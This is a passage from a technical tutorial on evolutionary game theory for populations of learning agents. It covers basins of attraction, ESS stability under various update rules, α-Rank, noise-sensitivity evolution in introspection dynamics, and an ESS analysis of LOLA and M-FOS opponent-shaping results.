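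The 71% figure is the probability of ending at Z only if every starting state is equally likely, which is often not the case. If X and Y have been in use for a long time and someone then introduces Z, the population starts near the X–Y mixture. Z must then start with more than one sixth of the population to take over, and it dies out if its share is smaller.

In the altered matrix, where Z earns 2.2 against Y instead of 1.8, the ratio z/y grows at the rate 0.5z + 0.2y. This rate is always positive, so Z takes over from every mixture that contains all three types.

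### Estimating basins by simulation

The boundary in this example is a straight line because Y and Z earn the same against X. In most matrices it is curved and has no simple formula, but an analyst can estimate the size of each basin:

1. Draw a starting state at random, with every state equally likely.
2. Run the replicator equation from there until the shares stop changing.
3. Record which stable state the population has reached.
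4. Repeat, and count how often each one occurs.

With 1,000 starting states, the estimate of a 29% basin has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

In the first step, drawing a number between 0 and 1 for each type and dividing each by the total produces too many states near the centre of the triangle. In the example, this method would put the basin of the X–Y mixture at 20% instead of 29%. The analyst can spread the states evenly by replacing each number u with −ln u before computing the total.

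Errors in the payoff matrix also affect the basin sizes. If Z's payoff against Y were 1.7 instead of 1.8, the X–Y mixture would attract 37.5% of starting states. At 1.9 it would attract 17%, and at 2.0 none. The mixture passes the ESS test at any value below 2.0, even though its basin shrinks gradually as the payoff rises. Repeating the simulation on the resampled matrices shows how uncertain the basin sizes are.

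### Why an ESS attracts nearby states

Taylor and Jonker introduced the replicator equation in 1978 and proved that, under an extra condition, every ESS is asymptotically stable. *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer, 1979) gave a short proof that doesn't need the condition.

1. Agents who mix in the proportions p earn more against x than the members of x earn on average: E(p, x) > E(x, x). This is the ESS definition in another form. The population x consists mostly of p with a small share of mutants, and the mutants earn less than p does.
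2. Let P be the product of the shares x_i, each raised to the power p_i. Among all population states, P is largest when x equals p.
3. Each share x_i grows at the rate f_i − f̄, and the powers p_i add up to one. It follows that dP/dt = P [E(p, x) − E(x, x)].

By the first step, the expression in brackets is positive near p. P therefore keeps rising, and the population approaches p.

For pure Z, P is Z's share of the population. The proof shows that this share rises in any population close enough to pure Z, but in the population with 10% X, 60% Y and 30% Z, the share fell at first. That population is in Z's basin but too far from pure Z for the proof to apply, so the size of a basin has to be calculated from the dynamics.

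There is no need to estimate basins of attraction when an ESS contains all the types. Hofbauer and Sigmund explain in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2003) that such an ESS attracts every starting state in which all the types are present.

The converse is false, as the earlier matrix with rows (0, 6, −4), (−3, 0, 5) and (−1, 3, 0) showed. A state can attract every mixture of all the types without being an ESS. Hofbauer's example is the hypercycle, a model of molecules arranged in a circle, each helping the next to replicate. Suppose A earns 1 against C, B earns 1 against A, C earns 9 against B, and all other payoffs are zero. Under the replicator equation, every mixture of all three types then converges to 9/19 A, 1/19 B and 9/19 C, although this state fails the second ESS condition.

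### Other update rules

The replicator equation is one of many rules by which a population could change. *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics* (Sandholm, 2010) proves that an ESS is also asymptotically stable under several other families of rules, provided that no absent type would earn as much as the residents. One of them is best-response dynamics, in which a few agents at a time switch to whichever type currently earns the most. An analyst who isn't sure how agents change type can therefore still expect ESSs to persist.

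The path to a stable state depends on the learning rule. Suppose agents copy anyone who earns more than they do, however small the difference. In the population with 10% X, 60% Y and 30% Z, Z then gains agents from the 60% who earn less and loses agents to the 10% who earn more, so its share rises immediately instead of falling first. The boundary z = 0.4y is the same under both rules because Z gains on Y whenever Z earns more than Y, but a curved boundary would generally shift.

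The update rule matters most in a matrix without an ESS. In rock–paper–scissors with a payoff of 2/3 for ties, the replicator equation moves the population closer and closer to the edge of the triangle, where one type after another makes up almost everyone for longer and longer periods. A simulation would eventually show a nearly pure population, but which type it was would depend only on when the simulation stopped. Under best-response dynamics, the population in the same game settles into a cycle of fixed size.

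In *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium*, Du (2026) studies a weaker requirement than the ESS. An equilibrium meets it if it is asymptotically stable under at least one rule that always adjusts in the direction of higher payoffs. In matrices without special coincidences, roughly half of the equilibria meet this requirement. The equal mixture in this version of rock–paper–scissors also meets it, so at least one such rule would bring the population back to the mixture, even though the population moves away from it under the replicator equation.

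### Changes in discrete steps

The replicator equation describes continuous change. If agents change type in rounds, for example because companies replace their trading programs once a month, a discrete rule is more suitable. The usual one is

x_i(t + 1) = x_i(t) (f_i + c) / (f̄ + c),

where c is a background payoff that every agent receives regardless of its type. Such a constant has no effect in the replicator equation, but here a larger c makes each step smaller. Another common rule multiplies each share by exp(η f_i), where η is the step size, and then rescales the shares so that they add up to one. Computer scientists call both rules multiplicative weights, and some learning algorithms use them to adjust the probabilities of a single agent's actions.

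Large steps can overshoot a stable mixture. Under the exponential rule, the hawk–dove population returns to one third Hawks only if η is below 3. At η = 4 it ends up alternating between about 5% and 62% Hawks, although the mixture is still an ESS. The rule with the background payoff can't overshoot when there are only two types, but it can with three. In rock–paper–scissors with a payoff of 0.4 for ties, the equal mixture is an ESS, yet the population spirals away from it if c is below 0.8.

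An analyst can check this with the eigenvalues of the matrix J from the previous section. Every eigenvalue λ, except the one that is always zero, must satisfy |1 + ηλ| < 1. For the rule with a background payoff, η is 1/(v + c), where v is the payoff all types in the mixture earn.

Avramopoulos proved that an ESS is asymptotically stable under the first rule if the step size is suitably chosen, possibly with a different value at each step. With a badly chosen step size, the shares can change chaotically. A simulation may fail to settle because of its step size rather than the payoff matrix, so the analyst should rerun it with smaller steps. But if real agents change type in large rounds, the oscillation is a real prediction about the population.

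### Finite populations and chance

In a population of m agents, the smallest possible invasion is one agent, a share of 1/m. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that resistance to smaller shares is then irrelevant. In a group with two X, two Y and one Z, the single Z makes up 20%, which is more than the one sixth that Z needs to displace the X–Y mixture.

Chance also matters, because a type can die out or take over by luck. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, use a simple model of this process. At each step the model draws two agents at random, and the first copies the second's type with probability

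1 / (1 + exp(−α(f₂ − f₁))),

where f₁ and f₂ are their payoffs and α is the strength of selection. When α is 0, copying is a coin toss. When α is large, agents almost always copy a better-paid agent and almost never a worse-paid one. Only the product of α and the payoff difference matters, so a value of α has no meaning without the scale of the payoffs.

If a newcomer's type earns d more than the residents' type at every stage, the probability that it eventually takes over the whole population is

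ρ = (1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−mαd)),

or 1/m if d is zero. In a population of 50, a newcomer with no advantage takes over 2% of the time. With αd = 0.1 the probability is 9.6%, so even a type with an advantage usually disappears. With αd = −0.1 it is 0.07%, so an inferior type occasionally succeeds.

When payoffs depend on the number of newcomers, the formula becomes

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ_l exp(−α Σ_k d_k)),

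where d_k is the newcomers' advantage when there are k of them, k runs from 1 to l, and l runs from 1 to m − 1. Consider the Y and Z types of the example, with m = 50 and α = 1. A single Y takes over a population of Z about 7 times in a million, and a single Z takes over a population of Y about 1.3% of the time. Selection acts against both newcomers while they are rare, but Y has to reach a share of 5/7 before it earns more than Z, and Z only has to reach 2/7.

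### How α-Rank orders the types

α-Rank turns these probabilities into a ranking. It assumes that new types appear so rarely that each one either takes over or dies out before the next arrives. The population is then almost always uniform, and it moves from one uniform state to another. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate ρ for every ordered pair of types.
2. Divide each ρ by the number of other types, because each is equally likely to appear next. This gives the probability of moving from one uniform population to another.
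3. Calculate the share of time that this process spends at each type in the long run.
4. Rank the types by these shares.

Every matrix has exactly one set of long-run shares for a given α, so the result doesn't depend on the starting state. The usual advice is to start with a small α and increase it until the ranking stops changing. OpenSpiel's *α-Rank* page documents a free program that calculates the shares and plots them against α.

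At high α, the size of a payoff difference no longer matters. In one example from Omidshafiei and colleagues' paper, Rock beats Scissors by 1, Paper beats Rock by 0.5 and Scissors beats Paper by 0.1. The Nash equilibrium has 1/16 Rock, 5/8 Paper and 5/16 Scissors. At high α, α-Rank gives each type a third, since each is certain to lose to one other type eventually. At intermediate values of α, the population spends the most time at Paper.

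A more serious problem for matrices between learners is that, in the single-population version, Omidshafiei and colleagues compare what the two types earn from each other, a_ij and a_ji, and leave out what each earns against its own type. This is harmless in constant-sum games such as Go, where they ranked seven versions of AlphaGo. In other games it is the mistake described earlier of comparing the two sides of one match. In hawk–dove, α-Rank would rank Hawk first and assign it all the long-run time, although Doves invade a population of Hawks. Even in games where FMTL takes over, α-Rank could never rank it above selfish learning, because an FMTL learner never earns more than its selfish partner.

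In the X, Y, Z matrix, X and Z earn 1 from each other, and both earn more than Y in direct matches. At high α, this version of α-Rank therefore spends half its time at X, half at Z and none at Y, even though both Y and Z invade a population of X. If the same process uses each type's average payoff in the current population, with 50 agents and α = 1, it spends more than 99.9% of its time at Z. For matrices between learners, an analyst should use average payoffs and check that the software uses them.

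Even then, α-Rank can't identify a stable mixture, because it describes only uniform populations. A mixture of X and Y would stay near half each for a very long time before one died out by chance, and new types would probably arrive in the meantime. In such cases, simulating the finite population directly, with a realistic rate of new arrivals, is better.

### Separate populations for two roles

If different populations fill the two roles of a game, only strict equilibria can be ESSs. In a strict equilibrium, each population consists of one type, and that type earns more than any alternative against the other population.

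When buyers and sellers form separate populations, no mixture of types can be an ESS, because newcomers to a population never meet one another. In a single population, a mutant that ties with the residents can still lose because it does badly against other mutants. But a new type of seller meets only buyers. If it ties with the resident sellers against the current buyers, its own spread doesn't change its payoff relative to theirs, and nothing drives it out. The types in a mixture all tie with one another, so any of them can increase its share without being driven back.

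Hawk–dove illustrates the difference. Suppose that one population consists of owners of a territory and the other of intruders, with Hawk shares x and y. The replicator equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 3y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 3x).

One third Hawks in each population is still an equilibrium, but it is unstable. If owners start with slightly more Hawks than intruders, intruders do better as Doves, which makes Hawk more profitable for owners. Eventually all owners play Hawk and all intruders play Dove. If intruders start with more Hawks, the result is the reverse, so the line x = y separates the two basins.

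A single population whose members alternate between the roles can reach the same result if it includes a type that plays Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder. This type earns 2/3 against the mixture with one third Hawks, the same as the residents do. It invades because it earns 1 against its own type, while the residents earn only 1/3 against it. A mixture may therefore look stable in an averaged matrix only because the analyst left out types that behave differently in each role.

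Mixtures can be stable if agents also meet others in their own role, as when sellers compete with other sellers. For such cases, *Oscillatory equilibrium in asymmetric evolutionary games* (Dubey, Chakraborty and Chakraborty, 2024) uses a definition of stability that requires residents to earn more than newcomers in at least one of the two populations after any small change in them. A mixture that meets this condition is asymptotically stable under the replicator equations.

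### What to report

An analysis should report the ESSs and the outcomes from several starting states. Useful starting states are equal shares of all types, each type in the majority with small shares of all the others, and the population's actual or likely composition. If types become available one after another, the analyst should also add them in that order, letting the shares settle before adding the next.

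Researchers who report basin sizes should also report the sampling error, the range across the resampled matrices and how they drew the starting states. They should specify the update rule, including its step size if it is discrete, and say whether there is one population or one per role. For a finite population, they should also give the number of agents, the strength of selection and the rate at which new types appear.

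## A complete worked case: learners that differ in how noisily they learn

Most analysts have to estimate a payoff matrix from simulated matches, but Couto, Santos and Hilbe chose a learning rule simple enough that they could calculate the exact payoffs with a formula. Their agent types all use this rule and differ only in payoff sensitivity, β.

### Introspection dynamics

The learning rule is called introspection dynamics. Two players play the same stage game over and over. At each step, one player, picked at random, compares its current payoff π with the payoff π′ that its other action would have earned against the opponent's current action. It then switches to the other action with probability

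φ = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(π′ − π))).

This is the copying rule of α-Rank with β in place of α, except that a player compares its own two actions instead of copying another player. With β = 0, the player chooses each action with equal probability, and with a very large β it almost never makes a mistake.

The worked example is a snowdrift game with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0.1 for cooperating with a defector, 1.5 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 for mutual defection. It has two equilibria in which neither player chooses at random. In each, one player cooperates and the other defects, and the defector gets the much better deal. Couto and colleagues compare a noisy learner with β = 2 and a sensitive learner with β = 16. Their switching probabilities are:

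| Opponent's action | Switch | Change in payoff | Noisy (β = 2) | Sensitive (β = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | to defection | +0.5 | 73.1% | 99.97% |
| Cooperate | to cooperation | −0.5 | 26.9% | 0.03% |
| Defect | to cooperation | +0.1 | 55.0% | 83.2% |
| Defect | to defection | −0.1 | 45.0% | 16.8% |

### From switching probabilities to payoffs

At any step the pair is in one of four states: CC, CD, DC or DD, where C is cooperation and D is defection. The chances of moving to another state depend only on the current one, so the process is a Markov chain. The table below gives these chances for a noisy learner paired with a sensitive one. The first letter of each state is the noisy learner's action.

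| From / to | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 0.1346 | 0.4998 | 0.3655 | 0 |
| **CD** | 0.0002 | 0.7747 | 0 | 0.2251 |
| **DC** | 0.1345 | 0 | 0.7815 | 0.0840 |
| **DD** | 0 | 0.2749 | 0.4160 | 0.3091 |

For example, the pair moves from CD to DD if the noisy learner is selected to revise its action (probability ½) and then switches to defection (probability 0.450), so the transition has probability 0.225.

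Over many steps, the share of time that the pair spends in each state approaches a fixed value. These four shares form the stationary distribution u, which satisfies u = uT, where T is the matrix above. An analyst can calculate it as

u = **1** (I + U − T)⁻¹,

where **1** is a row of ones, I is the identity matrix and U is a matrix filled with ones. Every state can be reached from every other when β is finite, so there is only one stationary distribution and the starting actions don't matter. The donation game studied by McAvoy and colleagues is different, because their learners can get stuck in mutual defection.

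If both players have the same β, the four shares are proportional to

exp(−β(T − R)), 1, 1 and exp(β(P − S)),

where R, S, T and P are the stage-game payoffs. In this game T − R is 0.5 and P − S is −0.1. The three pairings have the following distributions:

| Pairing | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy with noisy | 0.115 | 0.314 | 0.314 | 0.257 |
| Noisy with sensitive | 0.066 | 0.347 | 0.423 | 0.164 |
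| Sensitive with sensitive | 0.000 | 0.454 | 0.454 | 0.092 |

A learner's average payoff is the sum of the four stage-game payoffs, each multiplied by its share of the time. Against a sensitive opponent, the noisy learner earns

0.066 × 1 + 0.347 × 0.1 + 0.423 × 1.5 + 0.164 × 0 = 0.735.

The same calculation for each pairing fills the matrix:

| Payoff to the row learner | against noisy | against sensitive |
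|---|---|---|
| **Noisy (β = 2)** | 0.618 | 0.735 |
| **Sensitive (β = 16)** | 0.628 | 0.727 |

These are average payoffs over an unlimited number of learning steps, so the early steps have no effect on them.

A rare sensitive learner earns 0.628 among noisy ones, which earn 0.618 from each other. A rare noisy learner earns 0.735 among sensitive ones, which earn 0.727 from each other. Each type therefore invades the other, and the two coexist. Before rounding, the rare learner's advantage is 0.0106 if it is sensitive and 0.0085 if it is noisy, so the stable share of sensitive learners is 0.0106 / (0.0106 + 0.0085), or about 55%.

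Both types earn 0.683 in this mixture. A population of sensitive learners alone would earn 0.727, so noisy learners lower the average payoff when they invade.

### Why the noisier learner earns more in a mixed pair

When a noisy learner meets a sensitive one, the noisy learner earns 0.735 and the sensitive learner earns 0.628, because of how the pair moves between the two equilibria.

Suppose the noisy learner is cooperating and the sensitive one is defecting, which is the worse equilibrium for the noisy learner. Switching to defection lowers its payoff by only 0.1, so it makes this mistake 45% of the time when it revises its action. Both players then defect, and the sensitive learner is likely to respond by cooperating, which would bring the pair to the equilibrium that favours the noisy learner.

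The reverse move is less likely. In its better equilibrium, the noisy learner would lose 0.5 by switching to cooperation, so it switches only 27% of the time.

According to the transition table, the pair has about a 22% chance of leaving either equilibrium at each step. When it leaves the noisy learner's worse equilibrium, it next reaches the better one 60% of the time and otherwise returns to the worse one. When it leaves the better equilibrium, it next reaches the worse one 51% of the time. The noisy learner therefore spends 42% of all steps in its better equilibrium and 35% in its worse one.

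This advantage over the opponent is about ten times as large as the margins that determine invasion. Replacing one learner in a sensitive pair with a noisy one reduces the time spent in equilibrium from 91% to 77% and the pair's total payoff from 1.453 to 1.363. The noisy learner still earns slightly more than the sensitive learner it replaced, because its larger share of the total just outweighs the loss. Replacing one learner in a noisy pair with a sensitive one raises the time in equilibrium from 63% to 77%. The total payoff also rises, and although the sensitive learner gets the smaller share, it earns 0.01 more than the noisy learner it replaced.

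### How many runs would reveal the margins

Margins of about 0.01 are hard to detect in payoffs that range from 0 to 1.5. If each simulated run measured the payoffs once, after many learning steps, the sample-size calculation described earlier would require about 20,000 runs per cell for the first column and 28,000 for the second. Detecting each margin with 80% probability would take about twice as many runs.

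With only 100 such runs per cell, the estimated matrix would show coexistence about one time in five. Most of the time it would wrongly show one type dominating the other.

Averaging the payoffs within each run greatly reduces the number of runs needed, because the pair keeps moving among all four states. With averages over 1,000 steps, about 95 runs per cell are enough for the first column and 170 for the second. Averaging would not help with learners that get stuck, since a longer run would only repeat the same outcome.

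### Letting sensitivity vary continuously

The mixture of noisy and sensitive learners is stable as long as no other sensitivity is available. Adding a third type with β = 5.58 gives the following matrix:

| Payoff to the row learner | β = 2 | β = 5.58 | β = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **β = 2** | 0.618 | 0.576 | 0.735 |
| **β = 5.58** | 0.664 | 0.631 | 0.895 |
| **β = 16** | 0.628 | 0.496 | 0.727 |

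The new type has the highest payoff in every column, so it takes over from any mixture. Couto and colleagues found the value 5.58 by letting sensitivity take any non-negative value and change through small mutations.

The simulations start with 10,000 learners that all have sensitivity β = 0. Each step compares two learners' average payoffs over three random encounters each, and the learner with the higher average is likely to replace the other with a copy of itself. One copy in 200 has a sensitivity that differs from its parent's by at most 0.05. In the snowdrift game, sensitivity rose, then levelled off below 6.

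To calculate where it should stop, they used adaptive dynamics, a method for traits that vary continuously. It assumes an infinitely large population and mutations that are rare and very small. Nearly everyone then has the same sensitivity x when a mutant with sensitivity y appears. Let a(y, x) be the payoff of a learner with sensitivity y against one with sensitivity x. The mutant's invasion fitness is

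s_x(y) = a(y, x) − a(x, x).

This is the same within-column comparison as before, but the column is now a curve with a value for every possible mutant. The mutant invades if s_x(y) is positive.

The slope of this curve at y = x is called the selection gradient, D(x). When it is positive, slightly more sensitive mutants replace the residents, and when it is negative, slightly noisier ones do. A value x* at which the gradient is zero is a singular point. Two further conditions determine what happens there:

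- The point is convergence stable if dD/dx is negative at x*. Sensitivity then rises in populations just below x* and falls in those just above, so evolution leads to x*.
- The point is evolutionarily stable if ∂²s_x(y)/∂y² is negative at y = x = x*. The residents then earn more than any mutant close to them.

With a continuous trait, neither condition implies the other, although with a finite list of types every ESS attracts nearby population states. A value may resist all nearby mutants and still be impossible to reach, because populations that start slightly away from it evolve further away. Evolution may also lead to a value where the residents earn less than mutants on either side. At such a branching point, the population can split into two groups that evolve in opposite directions.

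The value 5.58 meets both conditions. Against residents with this sensitivity, a mutant with β = 4 earns 0.621 and one with β = 8 earns 0.615, while the residents earn 0.631. Much smaller mutations barely change payoffs, because the curve is flat at a singular point. The second derivative would be very hard to measure from simulated matches alone, so an exact formula is especially useful here.

As sensitivity evolves, the average payoff falls from 0.650, when everyone chooses at random, to about 0.615, when β is near 2.8, and then rises to 0.631 at the stable value. Evolution therefore leaves these learners slightly worse off than if they had all kept choosing at random.

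The value 5.58 depends on the scale of the payoffs, as α does in α-Rank. If all the payoffs doubled, the stable sensitivity would be 2.79.

### Results across stage games

Couto and colleagues repeated the calculation for all four classes of symmetric two-action game. They looked for the lowest singular point, which a population starting at β = 0 would reach first.

In most prisoner's dilemmas no such point exists, and sensitivity increases without limit. More sensitive learners defect more often and earn more than their opponents, but average payoffs fall as defection spreads. Noise has no strategic benefit if defecting gains the same amount whether the opponent cooperates or defects. The opponent's choices then don't depend on the learner's actions, so behaving erratically can't influence them.

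Exceptions occur when the gain from defecting on a cooperator is small compared with the gain from defecting on a defector. An opponent is then more likely to cooperate by mistake when the learner cooperates. This makes occasional cooperation worthwhile, and sensitivity settles at a finite value.

In snowdrift games, sensitivity settles at a finite value if either of two conditions holds. The first is that T − R exceeds S − P, so that a learner loses less by leaving its worse equilibrium than by leaving its better one. In the worked example, these differences are 0.5 and 0.1. The second condition is that S exceeds T, so that the cooperator has the better role, as in the hero game described earlier. The hawk–dove game with payoffs of 1, 0, 2 and −2 meets neither condition, and more sensitive learners do better there.

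The stag hunt can produce branching. In Couto and colleagues' example, sensitivity rises to 3.01, where both noisier and more sensitive mutants can invade. The population then splits into a group that evolves towards low sensitivity and acts mostly at random, and a group that evolves towards high sensitivity and nearly always chooses the best reply to its opponent. Couto and colleagues observed branching only in games where defection is risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to take either action.

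The earlier stag hunt, with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2, shows how two such groups can coexist. Let one type have β = 0 and the other a β so large that it practically never makes a mistake. Their long-run payoffs are:

| Payoff to the row learner | against random | against very sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Random (β = 0)** | 2.25 | 2.625 |
| **Very sensitive** | 2.625 | 2 |

Two very sensitive learners almost always hunt hares and earn 2 each. A random learner hunts stags half the time, and a very sensitive partner usually matches its choice. Such a pair hunts stags together in 37.5% of the steps, hunts hares together in another 37.5% and fails to coordinate in the remaining 25%. Each type therefore invades the other. The stable mixture has 62.5% random learners, and everyone earns about 2.39, which is more than either type would earn in a population of its own.

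*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports a related result for two agents who play a repeated stag hunt without knowing the payoffs and learn from experience. They coordinate on the better equilibrium when they learn slowly and are prone to mistakes. So noisy learning can help a pair, but whether noisy learners would spread also depends on how they do against more precise ones.

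Even some harmony games, in which cooperation is always the better action, have a stable finite sensitivity. A population that starts with low sensitivity evolves to that value, while one that starts with high enough sensitivity evolves towards ever more precise learning.

### Other learning rules

In introspection dynamics, a learner knows what its other action would have earned. To check whether the results depend on this rule, Couto and colleagues also studied four others: stochastic fictitious play, payoff-informed learning and two kinds of reinforcement learning. Each has a parameter λ that plays the same role as β.

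The patterns of invasion differed considerably between rules, but for each rule λ converged to a finite value in some stage games, most often snowdrift games and stag hunts. Noise can therefore be an advantage under several learning rules, though an analyst has to recalculate the particular values, such as 5.58, for each one.

The three outcomes (unlimited increase, a stable finite value and branching) also appeared in three-player public goods games and in a repeated game where pairs of learners chose between tit for tat and always defecting. In the repeated game, the outcome depended on how much future rounds counted.

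None of these models subtracts anything from a learner's payoff for learning precisely. An earlier version of the paper, *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2025), therefore suggests that imperfect learning may evolve for strategic reasons, not only because of limits on what a brain can do.

### Learners that misjudge their rewards

A learner can also influence its opponents by consistently favouring one action. McNamara, Houston and Leimar (2021), in *Learning, exploitation and bias in games*, studied this in groups whose members estimate the average reward from each of two actions and usually choose the one with the higher estimate. When groups of ten played hawk–dove, about half of the members learned to play mostly Hawk, and they earned more than the others, who learned to play mostly Dove.

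The researchers then biased one learner to overvalue the prize relative to the cost of injury, so it played Hawk more often than was immediately profitable. This reduced the others' rewards from playing Hawk, so they learned to play Dove more often, and the biased learner earned more than they did. A learning rule that values rewards accurately is therefore not evolutionarily stable in these groups. When the bias could evolve, it became substantial, especially in small groups, where one member has more influence on the rest.

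McNamara and colleagues compare the biased learner to the first player in a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to an action and the other then chooses its best reply. The first player can often do better than if both chose at once.

A calculation from *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* makes the advantage concrete. Five individuals repeatedly choose between two actions, and each earns 1 point for every other member who chose the opposite action. If everyone chooses at random with equal probability, each earns 2. Now suppose that one member always takes the second action and the other four learn. If each learner takes the second action with probability p, a learner earns

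- 3p + 1 on average from the first action
- 3(1 − p) on average from the second.

The learners adjust until these are equal, at p = 1/3. The member who never changes then earns 4 × 2/3 = 8/3, while each learner still earns 2. Always taking the first action would work equally well, so being extreme in either direction is an advantage.

This advantage can split a population of learners. The paper examines a producer–scrounger game, in which members of a group either search for food or take a share of what others find. Each learner inherits a bias α, which multiplies the value of scrounged food by e^(−α) and the value of food it finds itself by e^α. In groups of ten, evolution leads to α = −0.054, at which learners value scrounged food about 11% more highly than food they found themselves. But this α is a fitness minimum, so it meets the conditions for branching.

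The outcome then depends on how the bias is inherited. When offspring copied the bias of a single parent, apart from mutations, the population split into three types. One overvalued scrounged food, another overvalued food found by searching, and the third had little bias and learned to take whichever role the group left open. When offspring had two parents and inherited the average of their biases, the population stayed in a single cluster around the convergence-stable value. The single-parent case is the closer match for programs that spread by copying.

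The single-parent population also split without biased valuation, under a second learning rule in which the initial preference for one action could evolve. One type started out scrounging and the other was flexible. In hawk–dove, the selection favouring a split was very weak under both rules, and in general it weakened as groups grew.

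## How the choice of types decides the answer

An ESS is stable only against the types in the matrix. In the snowdrift game of the previous section, evolution among noisy learners led to a sensitivity of 5.58, where neither noisier nor more sensitive mutants could invade. A program that always defects and never learns can invade this population. A learner facing this defector gains 0.1 by cooperating, so the learner cooperates in 1 / (1 + exp(−5.58 × 0.1)) = 63.6% of steps, and the defector earns 1.5 × 0.636 = 0.954.

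| Payoff to the row type | Learner (β = 5.58) | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner (β = 5.58)** | 0.631 | 0.064 |
| **Always defect** | 0.954 | 0 |

Each type invades the other, and the stable mixture has about 84% defectors and 16% learners. Everyone then earns 0.157, a quarter of what the learners earned before. The value 5.58 is still the right answer for a population in which only sensitivity can change.

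### Testing a stable type with newcomers

An analyst who has found a stable type can test it with three kinds of newcomer:

- **Parameter variants.** These are copies of the type with, for example, half or twice the learning rate. In the previous section, learners with β = 2 and β = 16 formed a stable mixture until β = 5.58 joined them.
- **Fixed strategies.** In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the obvious ones are always-defect, always-cooperate and tit for tat. They are cheap to simulate. Always-defect often reveals that a learner gives in too easily, and always-cooperate may tie with a cooperative type and so reveal drift.
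- **Exploiters.** The analyst trains a new agent against the candidate, rewarding it only for its own payoff. The candidate must go on learning during these matches, because an exploiter may profit from the way it learns.

Testing a newcomer j against an established type i requires only one new payoff at first, a_ji, which j earns against i. If a_ji is larger than a_ii, which i earns against its own type, j can invade. The analysis must then be repeated with a full row and column for j, including its payoff against its own type. A successful invader may not last either, because it may do badly against its own type, as the defectors above do when they earn nothing from one another.

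The exploiter's payoff should be measured in fresh matches, because training selects the agent that scored highest in the training matches, and part of that score is luck. A search can miss an exploiter, so the analyst should report the search's training method and how long it ran.

The set of types should cover whatever could realistically appear, including agents that someone designs after studying the residents. It can leave out types that could never enter, even if they would succeed once there. For example, if a company decides which programs may enter a market, a type it would never admit has no effect on what happens there.

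### Duplicated types

Entering the same type several times changes the average scores and the starting shares, but not which behaviours are stable. The effect on scores and shares can be large. For example, suppose three programmers submit the same learner Y to the X, Y, Z game from the earlier sections, whose matrix has rows (0, 3, 1), (1, 2, 1.5) and (1, 1.8, 2).

| | One copy of Y | Three copies of Y |
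|---|---|---|
| Average score of X | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Average score of Y | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| Average score of Z | 1.60 | 1.68 |
| Outcome from equal shares for all entries | Z | X–Y mixture |
| Random starting states that lead to the X–Y mixture | 29% | 64% |

X rises from last place to first because it does well against Y, and Z falls from first place to last. The outcome from equal shares also changes, since Y now starts with 60% of the population instead of a third. The two stable states remain because a type's payoff in a given population doesn't depend on how many separate types Y is listed as. The only difference is that Y's half of the X–Y mixture can now be divided among its copies in any way.

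The analyst should merge exact duplicates before running the ESS test. Near-duplicates need more care, because if every setting starts with an equal share, ten settings of one algorithm get ten times the starting weight of a single setting of another. The starting shares should instead reflect how common each behaviour is likely to be.

### Naive learning, LOLA and M-FOS

Research on opponent shaping, which means influencing how an opponent learns, provides a practical case. The stage game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for defecting on a cooperator, and −3 for cooperating with a defector. Each agent's strategy is again a set of five probabilities. The algorithms and payoffs below date from 2017 to 2022.

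A naive learner treats its opponent as fixed and uses the gradient ascent described earlier. After each episode, it adds δ∇₁V₁ to its probabilities θ₁, where δ is the step size and ∇₁V₁ is the gradient of its own payoff V₁. Two naive learners almost always end in mutual defection.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced LOLA, which takes the opponent's next learning step into account. It assumes that the opponent is a naive learner and will change its own probabilities θ₂ by η∇₂V₂. LOLA then tries to raise the payoff it will have after that step. To a first approximation, its update is

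δ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first term is the naive update. In the second, ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in LOLA's strategy would alter the opponent's learning step, and ∇₂V₁ measures how much LOLA would gain from the altered step. Pairs of LOLA learners mostly learned tit for tat and averaged −1.06 per round, compared with −1.98 for naive pairs.

LOLA looks only one step ahead and needs to know the opponent's payoffs. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which has neither restriction. M-FOS treats the opponent's whole course of learning as a game in which each move is a choice of strategy for the next episode. The opponent learns after each episode, and then M-FOS moves again, for 100 moves in all. By trial and error over many such games, M-FOS learns which moves bring the highest total payoff. Against a naive learner, it plays tit for tat until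 the opponent cooperates, then alternates between extortion and defection.

### The ESS test on the published payoffs

Lu and colleagues matched these three algorithms and a fourth, M-MAML, which learns a good starting strategy and then proceeds like a naive learner.

| Payoff to the row learner | Naive | LOLA | M-MAML | M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.98 | −1.52 | −1.28 | −2.14 |
| **LOLA** | −1.30 | −1.09 | −1.04 | −2.09 |
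| **M-MAML** | −1.25 | −1.15 | −1.17 | −1.86 |
| **M-FOS** | −0.51 | −0.73 | −0.67 | −1.01 |

Without M-FOS, LOLA is the only ESS. LOLA learners earn −1.09 from one another, while a rare M-MAML learner would earn −1.15 against them and a rare naive learner −1.52. LOLA can also invade a population of either of the other two types.

When the matrix includes M-FOS, LOLA is not evolutionarily stable, because M-FOS earns −0.73 against LOLA, more than LOLA earns against itself. M-FOS has the highest payoff in every column, so it takes over from any starting mixture. M-FOS agents then cooperate with one another and earn −1.01 each.

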